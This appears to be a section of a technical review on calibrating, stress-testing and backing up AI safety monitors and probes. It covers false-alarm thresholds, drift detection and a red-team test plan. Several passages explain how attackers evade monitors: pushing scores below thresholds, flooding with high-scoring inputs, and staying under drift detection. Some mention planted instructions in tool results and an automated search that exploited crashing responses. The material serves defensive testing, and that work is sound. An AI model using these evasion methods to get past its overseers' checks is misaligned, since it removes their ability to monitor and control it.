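The developer should set the threshold at the second-highest score, the lowest threshold that keeps the chance of exceeding the limit below 5%. Letting 5 of the 100 examples raise an alarm, the intuitive choice, would exceed the limit more than half the time.

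With too few examples, even the highest score isn't a safe threshold. For a limit of 5%, the number of examples m must be large enough that 0.95ᵐ is at most 0.05, which requires at least 59 examples. A limit of 1% requires 299, and a limit of 0.1%, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used for one of their classifiers, requires 2,995.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one example. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm on each harmless task, each with a probability of 5%, it will raise at least one on about 40% of those tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Gao therefore groups repeated attempts at the same task and calibrates on the highest score in each group.

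The guarantee can fail even if nobody is trying to evade the monitor. In one of Gao's tests, an agent read tool results that contained planted instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. Gao calibrated the threshold on 100 cases to limit false alarms to 10%, but the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 new cases, or 18.7%. If the new cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of that many false alarms would have been below 0.2%. In another test, Gao had only 23 independent examples, but a 10% limit requires at least 29, so the method set no threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao rightly did not count this as a false positive rate of zero.

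The guarantee doesn't cover adversarial inputs, because it limits false alarms and not misses. If the threshold is 2.0 and an attacker lowers a harmful request's score from 3.1 to 1.9, the request gets through, while the false positive rate on harmless traffic stays as the developer calculated. Calibrating on harmful examples would limit misses only for attacks from the same distribution as those examples, and an attacker picks an input because the monitor misses it. The limit on false alarms can also fail if someone floods the system with harmless inputs chosen for their high scores.

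### Changing traffic and missing scores

Since the guarantee depends on stable traffic, a developer needs to know when the traffic changes. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compares the latest scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of recent ones are at or below 0.2, D is at least 0.3. The detector raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set on unchanged traffic.

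The detector caught 86.8% of the changes that Leong introduced. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 inputs on average to detect a change. Leong used classifiers that read text, but the method needs only their scores, so it would also work with a probe. However, the test changes were large, because the reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. The result therefore shows that the detector detects a change in the mix of scores, which can happen without the classifier becoming less accurate.

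A careful attacker would change much less. Replacing k of the latest 100 scores changes D by at most k/100. Two samples of 100 from the same distribution have a D of about 0.19 or more in 5% of comparisons, so a handful of attacks would be indistinguishable from chance variation. Successful evasions are even harder to notice this way because they score more like harmless traffic.

Drift detection is more useful as a reminder to recalibrate, but the detector itself also has to be calibrated. On mixed traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong reset the detector using representative examples. Leong also tried to correct the classifiers automatically after an alarm by reweighting old calibration examples to match the new traffic, but for three of the four classifiers the method gave every example the same minimum weight and so corrected nothing.

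A monitor can also stop working while its scores still look valid. Reasoning models use tokens to think before they answer, so a tight token limit can cut them off before they write a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. Software that turns an empty reply into a default score would hide this failure.

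Testing the token limit only on harmless prompts may not reveal that it is too low for harmful ones. o3 needed 46 tokens to give a valid score half the time on harmless prompts, but 117 on harmful prompts with an optimised suffix. Leong notes that prompt length or the suffix, rather than harmfulness, might explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the system should treat a missing score as a failure and send the input to another check.

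### A test plan

The tester should first set all thresholds to a false positive rate acceptable for the service, using harmless traffic excluded from the final test. The tester should then report the recall and false positive rate observed at those thresholds, rather than AUROC alone.

Next, the attackers should know about every deployed signal, including any confidence gate, and about any sampling of low-scoring requests. They should optimise against all the signals together. For a cascade, they should try both to push the probe's score below τ₁ and to fool the language model when the score lands between the thresholds. Before reporting that an attack failed, the tester should check that the attack can beat an easier target, such as the probe alone, because the failure may come from a badly designed attack, as in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on dropout.

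An attack should count as a success only if the harmful behaviour persists. Suppose 120 harmful requests get harmful answers and raise an alarm before optimisation. Afterwards, 90 of them no longer raise an alarm, but only 60 of those still get harmful answers. The evasion rate is 60 out of 120, or 50%. Counting all 90 would wrongly give 75%. The scoring also needs a rule for missing responses. When Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to improve their attack prompts, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. The researchers fixed this by counting it as a failure.

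The tester should report results separately for each level of access:

| Attacker's access | What the tester provides | What a low evasion rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| None | A different model on which to prepare inputs | Resistance to attacks copied from elsewhere |
| Queries | The service's replies, including blocked answers | Resistance to customers, up to the number of queries tested |
| Model weights only | The answering model, without its monitors | Resistance when the model is public but the monitors are secret |
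| White-box | All weights and thresholds | Resistance in the worst case, as far as the attack was strong enough |

A few failed attacks prove little. By the calibration formula, if 59 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that this attack succeeds less than 5% of the time. That bound does not apply to a better attack, and an attacker with thousands of attempts may need only one success.

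Tests should run on the same hardware and software settings as the real service. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained probes to classify film reviews and spam, then changed the numerical precision and the number of inputs processed together. On identical prompts, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed. But rounding differences can make a model choose a different token, which may change the rest of its answer. When the generated text differed, 12.9% of classifications changed. Testers should therefore repeat apparent evasions and report both the settings and how many individual classifications changed.

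Publishing these details would help outsiders judge a safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses as limited, and notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about them.

### Safeguards that don't read the model

An attacker's text can change the activations that even a well-tested probe depends on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal computations, therefore recommends treating such methods as one part of a layered defence. *Guillotine* (2025) argues that developers must supplement safety training by isolating the model while it runs, and proposes a specialised hypervisor, software that keeps a program separate from the rest of a computer system. It cites research showing that if training leaves any possibility of an undesirable behaviour in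 a language model, some adversarial prompt can bring it out.

The developer of an agent that manages a company's files could let it read the files but require a separate program to approve every deletion. That program would check whether a person had authorised the deletion, and its decision would not depend on how honest or confident the model seems. A planted instruction might cause the agent to attempt a deletion while keeping the probe's score low, but the deletion wouldn't happen without authorisation. This works only if every deletion goes through the program, the agent can't alter the program, and deletions are blocked when the program fails.

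Such limits are also useful when nobody is attacking, because a rule that blocks unauthorised deletions applies whatever the agent's reason for attempting one. Rescorla (2026) warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI systems can misbehave badly even under ordinary conditions.

Isolation can't replace monitoring when the text itself is harmful. A chatbot's answer to a request for help with a cyberattack can be dangerous even if the model has no access to files or the internet. Permission checks also can't easily catch harmful actions that the agent is allowed to take, such as sending a misleading email to an approved address, so developers still need to judge the content in both cases.
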